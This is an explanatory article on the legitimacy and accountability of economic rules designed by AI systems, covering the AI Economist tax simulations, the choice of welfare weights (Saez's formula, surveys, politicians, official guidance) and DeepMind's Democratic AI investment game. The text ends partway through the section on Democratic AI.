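# Legitimacy and accountability of AI-designed economic rules and institutions

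## How an AI system designs an economic rule, and what legitimacy and accountability mean

An economic rule sets in advance who pays, who receives and on what terms. Examples include income-tax schedules, pension formulas and auction formats. Legislatures, ministries and central banks write most public economic rules, with advice from economists. Since 2002, computer scientists have worked on another method, at first mainly for auctions and from 2020 also for taxes and redistribution. People specify what counts as a good outcome, and an AI system uses a simulated economy to search for the rule that produces the best results by that measure. Such a system is called an AI policy designer, though technical papers mostly use the word "planner".

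A rule in a simulation binds nobody until a government adopts it. People then owe money because of it, and they can fairly ask who chose it, by what right (legitimacy), and who will answer for it if it does harm (accountability). Both legitimacy and accountability depend on which parts of the work the AI system does and which parts people do.

### The design loop

Before the search begins, people fix the objective, the simulator, and the rule class. The objective is the quantity that the AI policy designer has to maximize. It is often a social welfare function, which combines everyone's well-being into one number so that policies can be ranked. The simulator is an artificial economy for testing rules before they apply to real people. It includes an agent model, which represents people and predicts how they will respond. The rule class is the set of rules the designer may choose from, such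 as all income-tax schedules with seven brackets.

The search then runs as follows:

1. The AI policy designer picks a candidate rule from the rule class.
2. The simulated people respond. They may work less, trade more, or move income from one year to another to save tax.
3. The objective turns the resulting economy into a score.
4. The designer changes the rule in a direction that seems to raise the score, and the loop returns to the first step.
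5. When the score stops improving, people look at the rule and decide whether to adopt it.

The second step is the reason for using a simulator. A tax changes the behaviour it taxes, so a schedule that looks best on last year's incomes may do badly once people adjust. Governments can rarely experiment with whole tax systems, and economists' formulas for the best tax hold only in simplified economies.

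### The AI Economist

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020), a paper from the business-software company Salesforce, describes a simulation in which four workers move around a grid, collect and trade wood and stone, and use one unit of each to build a house. A house earns the least skilled worker 11.3 coins and the most skilled 22.2. Each worker's score rises with coins, by a little less for each extra coin, and falls with effort. Without taxes, the two least skilled workers stopped building and sold materials to the others, although nobody had programmed this division of labour.

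Each run contains ten tax periods. At the start of each period, the AI policy designer sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets, whose boundaries the team copied from the US federal income tax. At the end of the period, the revenue goes back to the workers in equal shares. The designer can observe what the workers own but not how skilled they are or how hard they work.

The team's objective was productivity multiplied by equality. Productivity is the total number of coins the workers hold. Equality is one minus the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality, rescaled so that equality runs from 0, when one worker holds everything, to 1, when all hold the same. This formula has fairly definite implications about whose income matters. If the richest of the four workers ends up with one more coin after tax, the score stays the same, because the wider gaps to the other three exactly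 cancel the rise in the total. As long as the workers' ranking doesn't change, an extra coin adds 2 to the score if it goes to the poorest worker, 4/3 if it goes to the second poorest and 2/3 if it goes to the third poorest. These numbers are welfare weights, meaning how much one more unit for a given person counts in the score. The formula leaves out effort, so it gives no value to rest. Other weights are possible, and people disagree about which are right.

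The workers and the designer both learn by reinforcement learning, trying actions and repeating those that earn reward. Training is unstable because they learn at the same time. Each change in the tax affects which actions earn the workers the most reward, and each change in their behaviour affects which tax scores best. Zheng and colleagues therefore trained the workers without taxes first, then introduced taxes under a ceiling that rose gradually from 10% to 100%.

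The team compared the result with no taxes, with US federal rates for 2018, and with a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001. Saez gives the best marginal tax rate at an income z as

τ(z) = (1 − G(z)) / (1 − G(z) + α(z) × e(z))

where G(z) is the average welfare weight of people who earn more than z, and α(z) depends on how many people earn about z compared with how many earn more. The last term, e(z), is the elasticity: the percentage by which income rises when people keep one percent more of each extra coin. With G at 0.25, α at 1.5 and an elasticity of 0.5, the best rate is 50%. If people react twice as strongly, it falls to 33%.

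The AI-designed taxes scored 16% higher than the Saez taxes, the strongest baseline, on equality times productivity. Compared with no taxes, they raised equality by 47% and lowered productivity by 11%. The 16% needs some care because Saez's formula maximizes a weighted sum of people's well-being, not the product the team used for scoring. In a revised version, *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) searched for the elasticity that made the Saez taxes score best, and the margin was then 12% with four workers and 8.6% with ten. They also ran a much simpler economy with a single round of decisions, where Saez's formula is the right answer, and the AI policy designer arrived at nearly the same taxes. This is good evidence that the search works, but it doesn't show much about how the taxes would perform outside the game.

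The 2020 version included a trial in which people played for real money on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The players could not trade, and the team scaled the tax brackets down by a factor of three because people earned less than the simulated workers. An AI-designed schedule did about as well as Saez's on the product, and better on a measure that favours poorer players. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a review that shares an author with the AI Economist, called the human results "somewhat equivocal".

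In 2020 the team declined to endorse its tax schedule for the real economy, and in 2021 Zheng and colleagues described their results as "not ready to be implemented as real-world policy". They also warned that someone could manipulate a larger version of their work to increase inequality and "hide this action behind the results of an AI system".

### Designing a rule and applying one

Much of the argument about AI in government concerns decisions on individuals, such as which taxpayer to audit. In *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Christoph Engel (2026) distinguishes generating rules from applying them, and treats both as ways AI can strengthen or weaken a government's standing.

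When an AI system applies an existing rule, people can check its answers against the law. PolicyEngine's *PolicyBench* (2026) tests how well language models work out the taxes and benefits of 100 US households under existing law, and on 30 September 2026 the best of 46 models matched the reference amounts exactly in 95.0% of cases. A household that gets the wrong amount can point to the statute. A schedule that an AI system designs can't be checked this way, because it is right or wrong only relative to an objective that somebody picked. If that objective is bad, officials may still apply the schedule without error.

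The two can be hard to tell apart. Engel observes that AI makes very fine-grained rules feasible, which moves power from the officials who apply general rules to whoever writes the detailed ones. The AI Economist raises a related difficulty. A legislature could take seven tax rates from it and enact them as an ordinary law. But the team trained a neural network that sets new rates each period based on the state of the economy. Enacting the network itself would give it the power to set taxes for as long as the law stood.

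### Legitimacy, accountability and authorship

A rule has normative legitimacy if those who impose it have the right to do so, and perceived legitimacy if the people under it believe that they do. A rule can have one without the other. A government might persuade the public to accept a tax that it had no authority to impose, and people may consider a tax outrageous even though a parliament passed it properly. Philosophers have grounded the right to rule in consent, in fairness, or in real service to the governed. German constitutional law, as Engel describes it, makes legitimacy a practical test by requiring that any interference with freedom or property have a basis in a statute, and that the officials who act on it trace their appointment back to parliament.

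Political scientists also sort legitimacy by its source. Fritz Scharpf distinguished input legitimacy, which comes from citizens' participation, from output legitimacy, which comes from results. Vivien Schmidt later added throughput legitimacy, which comes from the quality of the procedure in between, including its openness and transparency. The obvious case for an AI-designed tax is output legitimacy, since the tax is meant to bring more equality for less lost production, but before adoption the only results are simulated. The tax's input legitimacy would depend on who chose the objective and whether citizens had a say in it, and its throughput legitimacy would depend on whether outsiders could inspect the simulator and get an answer to their objections.

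An experiment by Engel, Luigi Mittone and Azzurra Morreale suggests how these sources interact in people's minds. Participants earned money at a tedious task and owed 30% of it in tax, which went to organisations from a list of ten. They were willing to pay for influence over which organisation got the money, and those with more influence paid their tax more faithfully. Yet most believed, correctly, that others would also choose recipients they found acceptable. Engel concludes that they wanted participation mainly as a means to the outcome. If that also holds for national taxation, which is a large step from a laboratory, people might widely accept an AI-designed rule that performed well, even with very little participation. Whether the rule was normatively legitimate would remain an open question.

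Accountability is narrower than legitimacy. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defined it in 2007 as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. Publishing the code of an AI policy designer helps a forum ask good questions, but it doesn't oblige anyone to answer them. The software doesn't fit the role of actor either, because it has no office to lose. To find out who is accountable for an AI-designed tax, one has to look for a person or body that made one of the choices behind it.

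Democratic authorship means that citizens can regard the rules they live under as their own making. Jürgen Habermas required that the people to whom a law applies be able to see themselves as its authors. Rules can produce good results, and even leave citizens content, without meeting this standard. Rousseau had earlier insisted that a gifted outsider who drafts a people's laws should have no power to enact them.

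### What people still decide

Automated searches can turn up unfamiliar rules, but *Beyond Named Mechanisms* (2026) points out that they do so "within a supplied mechanism language and participant model". Someone has to supply both. In the AI Economist the human decisions included these:

| Decision | What Zheng and colleagues chose in 2020 | What else was open to them |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Equality times productivity | The sum of everyone's well-being, or that of the poorest alone |
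| Simulated economy | A grid with wood, stone, houses and four workers | A larger economy fitted to real data |
| Agent model | Self-interested workers with the same tastes | Workers who also care about one another |
| Rule class | One seven-bracket schedule for everybody | Taxes that vary from person to person |
| Comparison | No tax, US rates, Saez's formula | The Saez taxes with the best-scoring elasticity, as in 2021 |
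| Schedule for the human trial | One of several that had done well in simulation | Any of the others |
| Adoption | No endorsement | A recommendation to governments |

A government that adopted such a rule would also have to decide how long the rule stays in force and who may suspend or repeal it.

In an abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Zamboni on Artificial Intelligence in Legislative Governance* (2026), the legal scholar Mauro Zamboni separates gathering and analysing knowledge from legislative judgment, which belongs to democratically authorised institutions. Simulating an economic rule involves judgment, as adopting one does, because the simulation's score already includes a judgment about whose gains count before any legislator sees a result.

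People can make each of these decisions well or badly, and openly or silently. Openness is partly a matter of degree. The AI Economist team published its objective as a formula, but few readers of the phrase "equality times productivity" would guess that an extra coin for the richest worker adds nothing to the objective.

Governments that don't use AI also make such choices silently. Gilbert (2026), in *How AI can transform policymaking*, recalls watching "four blokes from the same school" produce a policy overnight in Downing Street for announcement the next morning. She also describes a £3.7 billion British probation reform of 2014 that paid private companies by results. The data on reoffending took two years to arrive, and nobody could attribute them to a particular company. The government introduced the reform without a pilot and over the objections of probation staff, and ending the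 contracts early cost another £467 million. AI-designed rules should be compared with the rules governments actually make, some of which are made this way.

### The technique in late 2026

In several newer systems, a language model designs the rule. *TaxAgent* (2025) reports that its language-model planner beat Saez's formula in simulation. In *LLM Economist* (2025), the Saez taxes did better when the simulated workers were purely rational, although that calculation started from the language model's own solution. Neither method is better in general, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives two reasons in its assessment of the AI Economist: the ranking depends on the welfare function, and on people not behaving in ways the simulator leaves out. Emigration and undeclared work would be obvious examples of such behaviour.

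For the most recent system, described in *Economic World Model*, Mi, Ming and colleagues (2026) trained simulated households on real data from US spending surveys. They then let a language model propose tax policies, test them in the simulator and select one. When they told it to maximize GDP, it generally chose lower and less progressive income taxes, and simulated GDP in 2025 was 8.89% higher than when the same language model chose without the simulator. When they changed only the instruction, telling it to maximize social welfare instead, it chose higher and more progressive taxes. Welfare rose by 34.40%, while hours worked fell by 12.39% and GDP by 11.11%.

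Simulated and actual American household consumption overlapped by 94.9%, but the simulator underestimated how many people do not work. It predicted that 7.0% of people would work no hours, compared with 24.1% in the survey data. This error matters because people who do not work are an important group in the study of tax and redistribution.

On the public record, no tax or benefit rule in force appears to have come from an AI policy designer. In 2025, Tacchetti and colleagues described the field as largely at the proof-of-concept stage. Governments mostly use AI for other tasks. Stan (2026), in *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write*, reports that congressional staff in the United States use chatbots to write bills, but the chatbots only draft text and do not search for a rule that maximizes a chosen objective. Google DeepMind's *Economic Policy for AGI* is closer to AI policy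 design. It uses an automated method with multiple AI agents to assess 24 labour, welfare and tax measures, and it favours a strategy built around a negative income tax, which pays people whose income falls below a threshold. However, it compares known options rather than searching for a new tax or benefit schedule.

AI-designed rules may be closer to practical use in commerce. Zheng and colleagues cite research that applied reinforcement learning to matching sellers with buyers' searches on Taobao, the Chinese shopping site, and to advertising at the search company Baidu. Those companies own their markets and can change the rules without a legislature's approval.

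## Choosing welfare weights for tax and redistribution

Nearly every tax change leaves some people richer and others poorer, so an AI policy designer can't rank two tax schedules until someone gives it welfare weights, which specify how much one person's gain counts against another's loss. Economists were debating these weights long before AI systems used them, and have looked for the right ones in ethical theory, surveys, politicians' behaviour and official manuals. The resulting weights differ enough to change a top tax rate by more than 30 percentage points.

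### Weights on top of utility

The usual objective is a weighted sum:

W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

Here u₁ is the first person's utility, a number for how well off that person is, and w₁ is the weight on it. Under utilitarian weights every w equals 1, so a unit of utility counts the same whoever has it. Inverse-income weights set each w to one divided by the person's income, which favours low earners. Worst-off-first weights, usually associated with the philosopher John Rawls, put all the weight on the person with the lowest utility. A reform that makes everyone else much better off then adds nothing to the score unless it also helps that person.

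Economists normally assume that each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, so a dollar counts for more when it goes to a poorer person, even if everyone's utility has equal weight. With logarithmic utility, a common choice, an extra dollar is worth four times as much to someone on $20,000 as to someone on $80,000. An explicit weight multiplies that ratio. The table shows how many dollars the richer person would have to gain to match one extra dollar for the poorer person.

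| Weights | If every dollar adds the same utility | If utility is the logarithm of income |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 1 | 4 |
| Inverse-income | 4 | 16 |
| Worst-off-first | No amount is enough | No amount is enough |

A government that picks inverse-income weights with a ratio of four to one in mind may end up with sixteen to one if utility is also concave. In 2021 Zheng and colleagues used both in one of the AI Economist's objectives. The designer maximized the average of simulated workers' concave utilities, weighted by the inverse of pre-tax income. (The team called this objective utilitarian, although utilitarians normally weight everyone equally.) The AI-designed taxes scored 8% higher on it than Saez's. The weights depend on actual rather than potential earnings, so a skilled worker who works little counts for more than an equally skilled one who builds houses all day.

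The two layers need different justifications. Concave utility is a claim about how much good money does people, and evidence can bear on it. Giving extra weight to people with low utility rests on the moral claim that a given improvement matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off. Readers can't tell which of the two is meant from a formula written only in terms of income. Layard and Oparina (2026), in *What is the public's social welfare function?*, note that economists usually attribute the concavity of such a formula to money doing less good as people get richer, which leaves the underlying ethics utilitarian.

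### What "productivity times equality" implies

The AI Economist's better-known objective, equality multiplied by productivity, has no visible weights, but it still fixes the trade-off between the two. A 1% rise in either makes up for a fall of about 1% in the other, because 1.01 × 0.99 is almost exactly 1. Compared with no taxes, the 2020 taxes raised equality by 47% and lowered productivity by 11%, so the product rose by about 31%.

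Someone could care about both equality and production and still reject that rate of exchange between them. Suppose a government raised equality to a power k before multiplying it by production. If k were 1, this would be the team's objective. If k were below about 0.3, the same changes in equality and production would give the economy without taxes the higher score. Simulation can't determine k, because k expresses how much production people should be willing to give up for equality.

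Multiplying equality by production also means that the same rise in equality justifies a larger percentage loss of production when equality is low. If equality stands at 0.20, a rise of 0.01 is a 5% improvement and justifies losing nearly 5% of production. If it stands at 0.80, the same rise justifies losing only a little over 1%. One could defend this on the ground that equality is more urgent where there is less of it, but it follows from the decision to multiply, and adding the two quantities would give a different pattern.

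### From a weight to a tax rate

At the top of the income scale, Saez's formula becomes simple enough to work by hand:

t = (1 − g) / (1 − g + a × e)

The top rate t applies to income above some high threshold. The weight g is the value of an extra dollar to top earners, compared with a dollar of public revenue. The number a measures how thin the top tail of incomes is. When a is 1.5, people above the threshold earn three times the threshold on average. A higher value means fewer very large incomes. The term e is again the elasticity, measured here on the income people report for tax.

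The formula comes from weighing the effects of a small increase in the top rate. For each dollar the increase would raise if nobody reacted, top earners lose a dollar that society values at g, so the net gain is 1 − g. But top earners also report less income, which costs a × e × t/(1 − t) in lost revenue. At the best rate, the gain equals the cost, and solving for t gives the formula.

The rates below assume that a is 1.5. In *Who Should Get Money?*, Capozza and Srinivasan (2024) describe an elasticity of 0.25 as a mid-range estimate.

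| Weight on top earners (g) | Top rate if e = 0.25 | Top rate if e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 57% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 40% |
| 0.75 | 40% | 25% |

Giving top earners' welfare a weight of zero leads to the tax rate that raises the most revenue, 73%. Worst-off-first weights lead to the same rate, because top earners then matter only as a source of money for the worst-off person, and a higher rate would raise less money.

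The same percentages appear in both columns because halving 1 − g has the same effect as doubling e. A minister given a recommendation of 57% can't tell from the number whether the designer gave top earners half weight and expected a mild reaction, or gave them no weight and expected a strong one. Economists can try to estimate the size of the reaction from data, but data can't settle the weight, so anyone reviewing an AI-designed tax needs to see the two numbers separately.

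### What theory settles

The best-known argument for using a weighted sum at all is a theorem the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. He assumed that each person's preferences among gambles satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, that society's preferences do too, and that society is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is. He proved that society must then rank options by a weighted sum of individual utilities.

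The theorem doesn't determine the weights. A person's choices among gambles determine their utility only up to a choice of zero and unit, much as temperature can be measured in Celsius or Fahrenheit. If we multiply all of Ann's utilities by ten and divide her weight by ten, W ranks every option as before. "Equal weights" therefore has no meaning until someone has decided what counts as the same amount of well-being for Ann and for Bob.

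How to choose welfare weights is still an open problem. Hammitt (2026), in *Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals*, finds that every method of estimating how the value of money varies between people needs strong assumptions, and suggests that weights must come from judgment. He also finds that older people are likely to get smaller weights than younger people with the same income, partly because they have fewer years left, a result that would probably surprise a legislature. Layard and Oparina are less concerned about comparing people. They accept that such comparisons are imperfect, but argue that people's answers about life satisfaction would hardly correlate with their circumstances if the scales they used had nothing in common.

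There are also objections to Harsanyi's conditions. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond considered a government that can give a benefit to only one of two people with equal claims. The equally weighted sum of their utilities is the same whether the government tosses a coin or just picks one of them, yet many people think the coin toss is fairer. If they're right, a sum of utilities leaves out the fairness of how an institution reaches its results.

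Saez and Stantcheva (2016), in *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights for Optimal Tax Theory*, responded to a different set of complaints about utilitarianism, several of which they had listed in slides from 2014. Utilitarianism takes no account of whether income comes from work or luck, or of what people would have done without the tax. It also limits redistribution only because taxes reduce output. If taxes didn't affect behaviour, it would recommend redistributing until incomes were equal, since moving a dollar from a richer person to a poorer one raises total utility.

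Saez and Stantcheva proposed attaching weights directly to each person's gains and losses in money. A small reform counts as an improvement if the weighted gains and losses add up to a positive total. The weights can depend on whatever a society considers relevant to fairness. For example, a society concerned about poverty could set them to zero above the poverty line. Saez and Stantcheva argue that suitable weights can also represent libertarianism and equality of opportunity.

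This flexibility may have a serious drawback. Sher (2021), in *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights Imply Inconsistent Comparisons of Tax Policies*, argues that judgments about small reforms add up to judgments about large ones, and that these large comparisons contradict one another whenever the weights aren't of a utilitarian kind. An economist judging one modest reform might accept that. The problem looks more serious for an AI policy designer, which searches by making a long series of small improvements. Without a consistent ranking, it could improve the tax at every step and still finish with one no better than the first.

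If a government takes its welfare weights from theory, the economists who write the formula are in practice the ones who choose them. Economists can show what follows from a set of weights, and sometimes that the weights conflict with other things people believe, but their expertise doesn't give their own moral views any special standing.

### Asking the public

One remedy is to ask the people who will live under the tax. In *What is the General Welfare?*, Manski (2025) urges economists to build social welfare functions from people's actual preferences, including their differing ideas of equity. Capozza and Srinivasan tried to measure such preferences in experiments with 3,957 Americans.

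Participants made decisions about pairs of real people whose after-tax incomes ranged from $8,000 to $500,000. Each person in a pair started with $1,500. Participants chose between moving $500 from the richer person to the poorer one and a second transfer, in which the amount taken could differ from the amount given. If a participant finds taking $1,375 from the richer person and giving $625 to the poorer one exactly as good as the $500 transfer, they are willing to take another $875 from the richer person to give the poorer one another $125, so they value a dollar to the richer person at a seventh of a dollar to the poorer one. In most versions the money was real, and the researchers would carry out one decision by one randomly selected participant.

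On average, the weights fell as income rose, with an elasticity of −0.34. If a dollar to one person has a weight of 1, a dollar to someone with twice the income has a weight of about 0.79, and a dollar to someone with ten times the income has a weight of about 0.46. (Capozza and Srinivasan give 0.66 for twice the income, but the curve they fitted implies 0.79.) But about 35% of participants gave higher weights to richer people, possibly because some of these participants wanted to undo existing redistribution. Republicans favoured the poor on average, but less than other participants did.

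Capozza and Srinivasan then put the weights into Saez's tax formula. The resulting optimal marginal rates averaged between 41% and 53%. The average is 28% under current US taxes and 62% with the weights many economists use, which are inversely proportional to consumption. By these figures, Americans want more redistribution than they have, but less than much of the research on optimal taxes assumes.

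The answers varied a lot with the design of the experiment. Among participants with no personal stake, those who saw the recipients' exact incomes produced an elasticity of −0.53, while those who saw income brackets produced −0.07, which is close to treating every dollar alike. When the choices were hypothetical, the elasticity was −0.76. Comparing everyone with a person earning $500,000 instead of $70,000 reduced it from −0.37 to −0.10, partly because the available choices then put a tighter limit on how far the weights could differ. The range behind the 41% and 53% comes from three of the eight versions.

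The weights also partly reflected participants' beliefs about facts, including whether higher taxes on the rich hurt the economy. In AI policy design, the simulator already predicts how taxes affect production, so a designer that used these weights would count some of the damage twice.

Layard and Oparina asked about well-being itself, which isolates the second layer of judgment. In August 2025, 2,068 British adults rated how important it is to raise someone's life satisfaction by one point on a scale from 0 to 10, depending on where the person starts. The median rating for moving someone from 9 to 10 was 49, with a move from 2 to 3 set at 100. From these answers, Layard and Oparina estimated aversion to inequality at 0.48, where zero represents a pure utilitarian and infinity represents someone who cares only about the worst off. A value of 0.48 is roughly the same as adding up the square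 roots of everyone's life satisfaction.

Many respondents struggled, and 21% said that the questions made no sense at all. The estimate was −0.10 in that group and above 0.6 among those who found the questions clearest. A government using the survey would have to decide whether to keep the confused respondents' answers, which pulls the weights towards treating every point of well-being equally, or drop them and leave out a fifth of the public.

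The choice of method matters even more. Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025), in *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, asked 300 British adults to choose between certain and risky outcomes, for themselves and for society, and found that most disliked inequality in society more than risk to themselves. Layard and Oparina compared these results with their own on the same scale. If raising someone's life satisfaction from 2 to 4 is worth 100, then raising someone's from 8 to 10 is worth over 50 in their own survey and between about 2 and 12 in that of Cooper and colleagues. Similarly, in research on income, people asked about taking money from one person to give to another appear much less averse to inequality than people asked to choose between whole societies.

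I would not conclude from this that surveys are useless.

In nearly all of the surveys, the typical respondent favours people who are worse off. But the surveys can't produce a precise number that is independent of the researchers' choices, such as which questions to ask, which versions to keep and whether to report the median or the mean. In Layard and Oparina's survey, the choice between median and mean alone changes the estimate from 0.48 to 0.62.

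### Learning from politicians

Elected politicians have a mandate that survey respondents lack. In *Politicians' Social Welfare Criteria*, Ambuehl, Blesse and colleagues (2023) invited all 2,588 members of Germany's federal and state parliaments to an anonymous experiment, and 423 took part. Each legislator saw how five citizens ranked three political foundations and decided which foundation would receive €30. The researchers hid the foundations' names so that legislators couldn't favor their own side.

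In one case, three of the five citizens ranked foundation A first and B second, while the other two ranked B first and A last. About three quarters of the legislators chose B, the compromise, over the majority's first choice. Across all the cases, legislators picked the compromise 56% of the time. They would have picked it 30% of the time if they had maximized the total value they believed the citizens put on the donations. Members of the public made much the same choices.

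The experiment is good evidence that German politicians care more about sparing people their worst outcome than a utilitarian would. It doesn't yield a tax schedule, because it measured weights on first, second and third choices among small donations, and nobody knows how to convert these into weights on incomes.

Another method starts from the taxes that politicians propose and runs the optimal-tax formula backwards. For the top rate, this gives

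g = 1 − a × e × t / (1 − t)

If a is 1.5 and e is 0.25, a party that proposes a top rate of 50% acts as if a dollar to top earners were worth 63 cents of revenue, which is a welfare weight of 0.63. If e is really 0.5, the same proposal implies a weight of 0.25. A rate above the revenue-maximizing one implies a negative weight, as though taking money from the rich were good in itself.

*Revealed social preferences of Dutch political parties* (Jacobs, Jongen and Zoutman, 2017) applied the method to the Dutch election of 2002. Dutch parties voluntarily send their tax plans to the CPB, a government forecasting institute, which calculates the effects before the vote. The researchers therefore had unusually detailed proposals from four parties, ranging from the Socialists to the conservative-liberal VVD.

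All four parties gave the highest weight to people on middle incomes, above the working poor. The weights on the rich were around zero or slightly negative. The negative values disappeared when the researchers assumed that people react less to taxes, but middle incomes kept the highest weight under every assumption they tried. The parties' weights differed far less than their campaigns suggested, and all stayed close to those implied by the existing tax system.

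Jacobs and colleagues call these numbers "political weights" because they doubt the numbers represent anyone's idea of a good society. Parties want the votes of the large middle group, they must form coalitions after the election, and organized interests can block reform. Capozza and Srinivasan found that the US public's weights favour the poor three to six times as strongly as those implied by the country's income tax. Giving high earners' views extra influence could account for 44% to 58% of that gap.

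An AI policy designer that used inferred weights would therefore endorse the results of whatever political power produced the present tax. The reasoning is also close to circular, because the method finds the weights under which the current tax is best, and a designer with the same model of the economy will then recommend roughly that tax. When Capozza and Srinivasan calculated the best rates using the weights implied by the US income tax, they got rates similar to the existing ones. A defender could answer that inferred weights, unlike survey results, come from taxes that an elected legislature enacted. But legislators voted for rates, not weights, and many would probably be surprised to learn that their tax implies a higher weight for middle earners than for the poor. It seems better to use the method to show legislators these weights than to have an AI design taxes with them.

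### Official guidance

Some governments have published welfare weights for judging regulations and spending projects. The 2022 edition of the Green Book, the UK Treasury's manual for appraising policy, allowed officials to weight gains and losses by income with an elasticity of −1.3. A pound to a household on half the median income then counts about two and a half times as much as a pound to a household at the median. This accounts for an extra pound being worth less to people with higher incomes. According to Layard and Oparina, evaluations that measure well-being directly still tend to count each point equally, however satisfied the person already is.

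In the United States, the equivalent document is Circular A-4, in which the White House's Office of Management and Budget tells agencies how to analyse regulations. The office proposed a revision in April 2023, took public comments and issued the final version that November. *Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation* (2025) describes how the revision let agencies use weights based on the value of extra income to people at different income levels. The office estimated the elasticity at −1.4.

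*Utilitarianism comes to benefit-cost analysis* (Crooked Timber blog, 2023) explained the idea with a simpler case, in which equal percentage changes in income count equally. A policy that halved Elon Musk's income and doubled that of one randomly chosen household would then be neutral. The post predicted that a proposal this radical was "almost certain to be killed off".

It survived into the final text. *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4* records that the new version applied to proposed rules from 1 March 2024 and that the office rescinded it in February 2025. A January 2025 executive order, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation*, had required this and brought back the 2003 version. Agencies had barely begun to use the weights. In a 2025 article for the think tank Equitable Growth, a former Food and Drug Administration employee recalls working in 2024 on the first analysis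 using them to appear in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.

Officials choose the weights here, and politicians can overrule them. The main objection is that officials may be making moral decisions and presenting them as measurement. *Distributional weighting and welfare-equity tradeoffs* distinguishes two kinds of weight. "Utility-weights" correct for the fact that a dollar means less to the rich, and the article considers them necessary for measuring welfare at all. "Equity-weights" express special concern for the disadvantaged, and the article would leave these to democratically accountable decision makers. But if Hammitt is right that even the value of a dollar to different people is a matter of judgment, officials can't set utility-weights on technical grounds alone.

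Still, the American episode had features that the other sources of weights lack. The office published its numbers and answered public comments, and the policy was repealed after an election changed who was in charge. Congress did not vote on its adoption or repeal.

Several of these weights can go on a single scale. Suppose that a dollar of public revenue is worth as much as a dollar to someone with typical consumption, and that top earners consume ten times as much. With a at 1.5 and e at 0.25, the top rates would be roughly these:

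| Source of the weights | Elasticity | Weight on top earners (g) | Top rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferred from the US income tax | −0.10 | 0.79 | 35% |
| US public, lower estimate | −0.3 | 0.50 | 57% |
| US public, higher estimate | −0.6 | 0.25 | 67% |
| Inverse to consumption | −1 | 0.10 | 71% |
| Green Book, 2022 | −1.3 | 0.05 | 72% |
| Circular A-4, 2023 | −1.4 | 0.04 | 72% |

The two official manuals were not meant for setting income taxes. The assumption about consumption is only illustrative, but the pattern doesn't depend much on it. Once the weight on top earners is small, reducing it further hardly changes the top rate, which can't go above 73%. The largest jump in the top rate is between the weights inferred from existing taxes and the lower estimate from the public. The remaining differences matter more further down the income scale. In Capozza and Srinivasan's calculations, going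 from the higher public estimate to inverse-consumption weights raises the average marginal rate by nine percentage points.

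## Training an AI designer to win a majority vote

Developers can tell an AI policy designer to find the rule that gets the most votes from the people who will live under it, whatever their reasons, instead of giving it welfare weights. A team at the AI company DeepMind tried this in a small economic game and called the method Democratic AI. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) argue in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* that the method means AI researchers, who may be biased or unrepresentative, don't have to choose an objective.

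### The investment game

Four players receive coins at the start of every round. One player, chosen at random, always gets ten. The other three all get the same number, which is two, four, six, eight or ten depending on the group. Each player privately chooses how many coins to put into a common fund and keeps the rest. The fund grows by 60%, and a redistribution rule called the "referee" divides it among the four players, who have to work out from their payouts what the rule rewards.

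The team compared the AI-designed rule with three principles from political philosophy. Suppose that the richer player gives five coins and the other three, who have four coins each, give four, one and none. The fund of ten coins grows to 16, and the principles divide it like this:

| Player's contribution | Strict egalitarian | Libertarian | Liberal egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 10 coins | 4 | 8 | 4.6 |
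| 4 of 4 | 4 | 6.4 | 9.1 |
| 1 of 4 | 4 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| 0 of 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The strict egalitarian rule splits the fund equally among the four players. Each coin contributed grows to 1.6 coins, but its contributor gets back only 0.4, so a selfish player contributes nothing, even though all four would be better off if everyone contributed. The libertarian rule returns each player's own contribution plus the 60% growth, which makes contributing worthwhile but preserves the richer player's lead. The liberal egalitarian rule pays players according to the fraction of their coins they contributed, so that their payout depends on their choices and not on how many coins they happened to start with.

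In a first experiment with 756 people, contributions fell from round to round under the strict egalitarian rule and rose under the libertarian one. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, poorer players learned to give more, but the richer player did not, and gave less when the others were poorer. To win votes, a rule therefore has to appeal to three poorer players without discouraging the richer player, who has the most to contribute.

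### Simulated players who vote

Koster and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate people, because training the designer on live players would have been too slow and expensive. The networks learned from 4,809 ten-round games from earlier trials. Each network took the place of one player and predicted that player's next contribution from the game so far.

The simulated players also needed a way to vote. In the trials, the best predictor of someone's vote was how much the fund had paid them relative to the coins they started with. The team turned this into a formula for the probability of voting for rule A over rule B:

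P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−1.4 × (r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A is the player's total payout under rule A over ten rounds, divided by the player's coins per round. If a player has four coins per round and A pays them four more coins in total than B does, then r_A − r_B is 1 and the player votes for A about 80% of the time.

This formula implicitly reintroduces welfare weights. One more coin raises r five times as much for a player who has two coins a round as for a player who has ten. It also changes the probability most when the player is close to undecided. A designer that maximizes these votes will therefore favour poorer players and undecided players, even though the researchers based the formula on evidence about how people vote, not on a view about justice.

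The designer also needed a rival rule to compete against for votes in training. The researchers defined a family of rules with two settings. One sets how far a player's payout depends on their own contribution or on other people's, and the other sets whether contributions are measured in coins or as a fraction of what the player had. All three principles belong to this family. The liberal egalitarian rule won a simulated tournament among rules in the family, so the researchers chose it as the opponent.

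The designer then adjusted its rule 10,000 times, each time after about a thousand simulated games, to raise the average number of votes it received rather than its chance of winning a majority. A fourth vote in a group of four therefore counted as much as the third, which would turn a tie into a majority.

### The rule it learned

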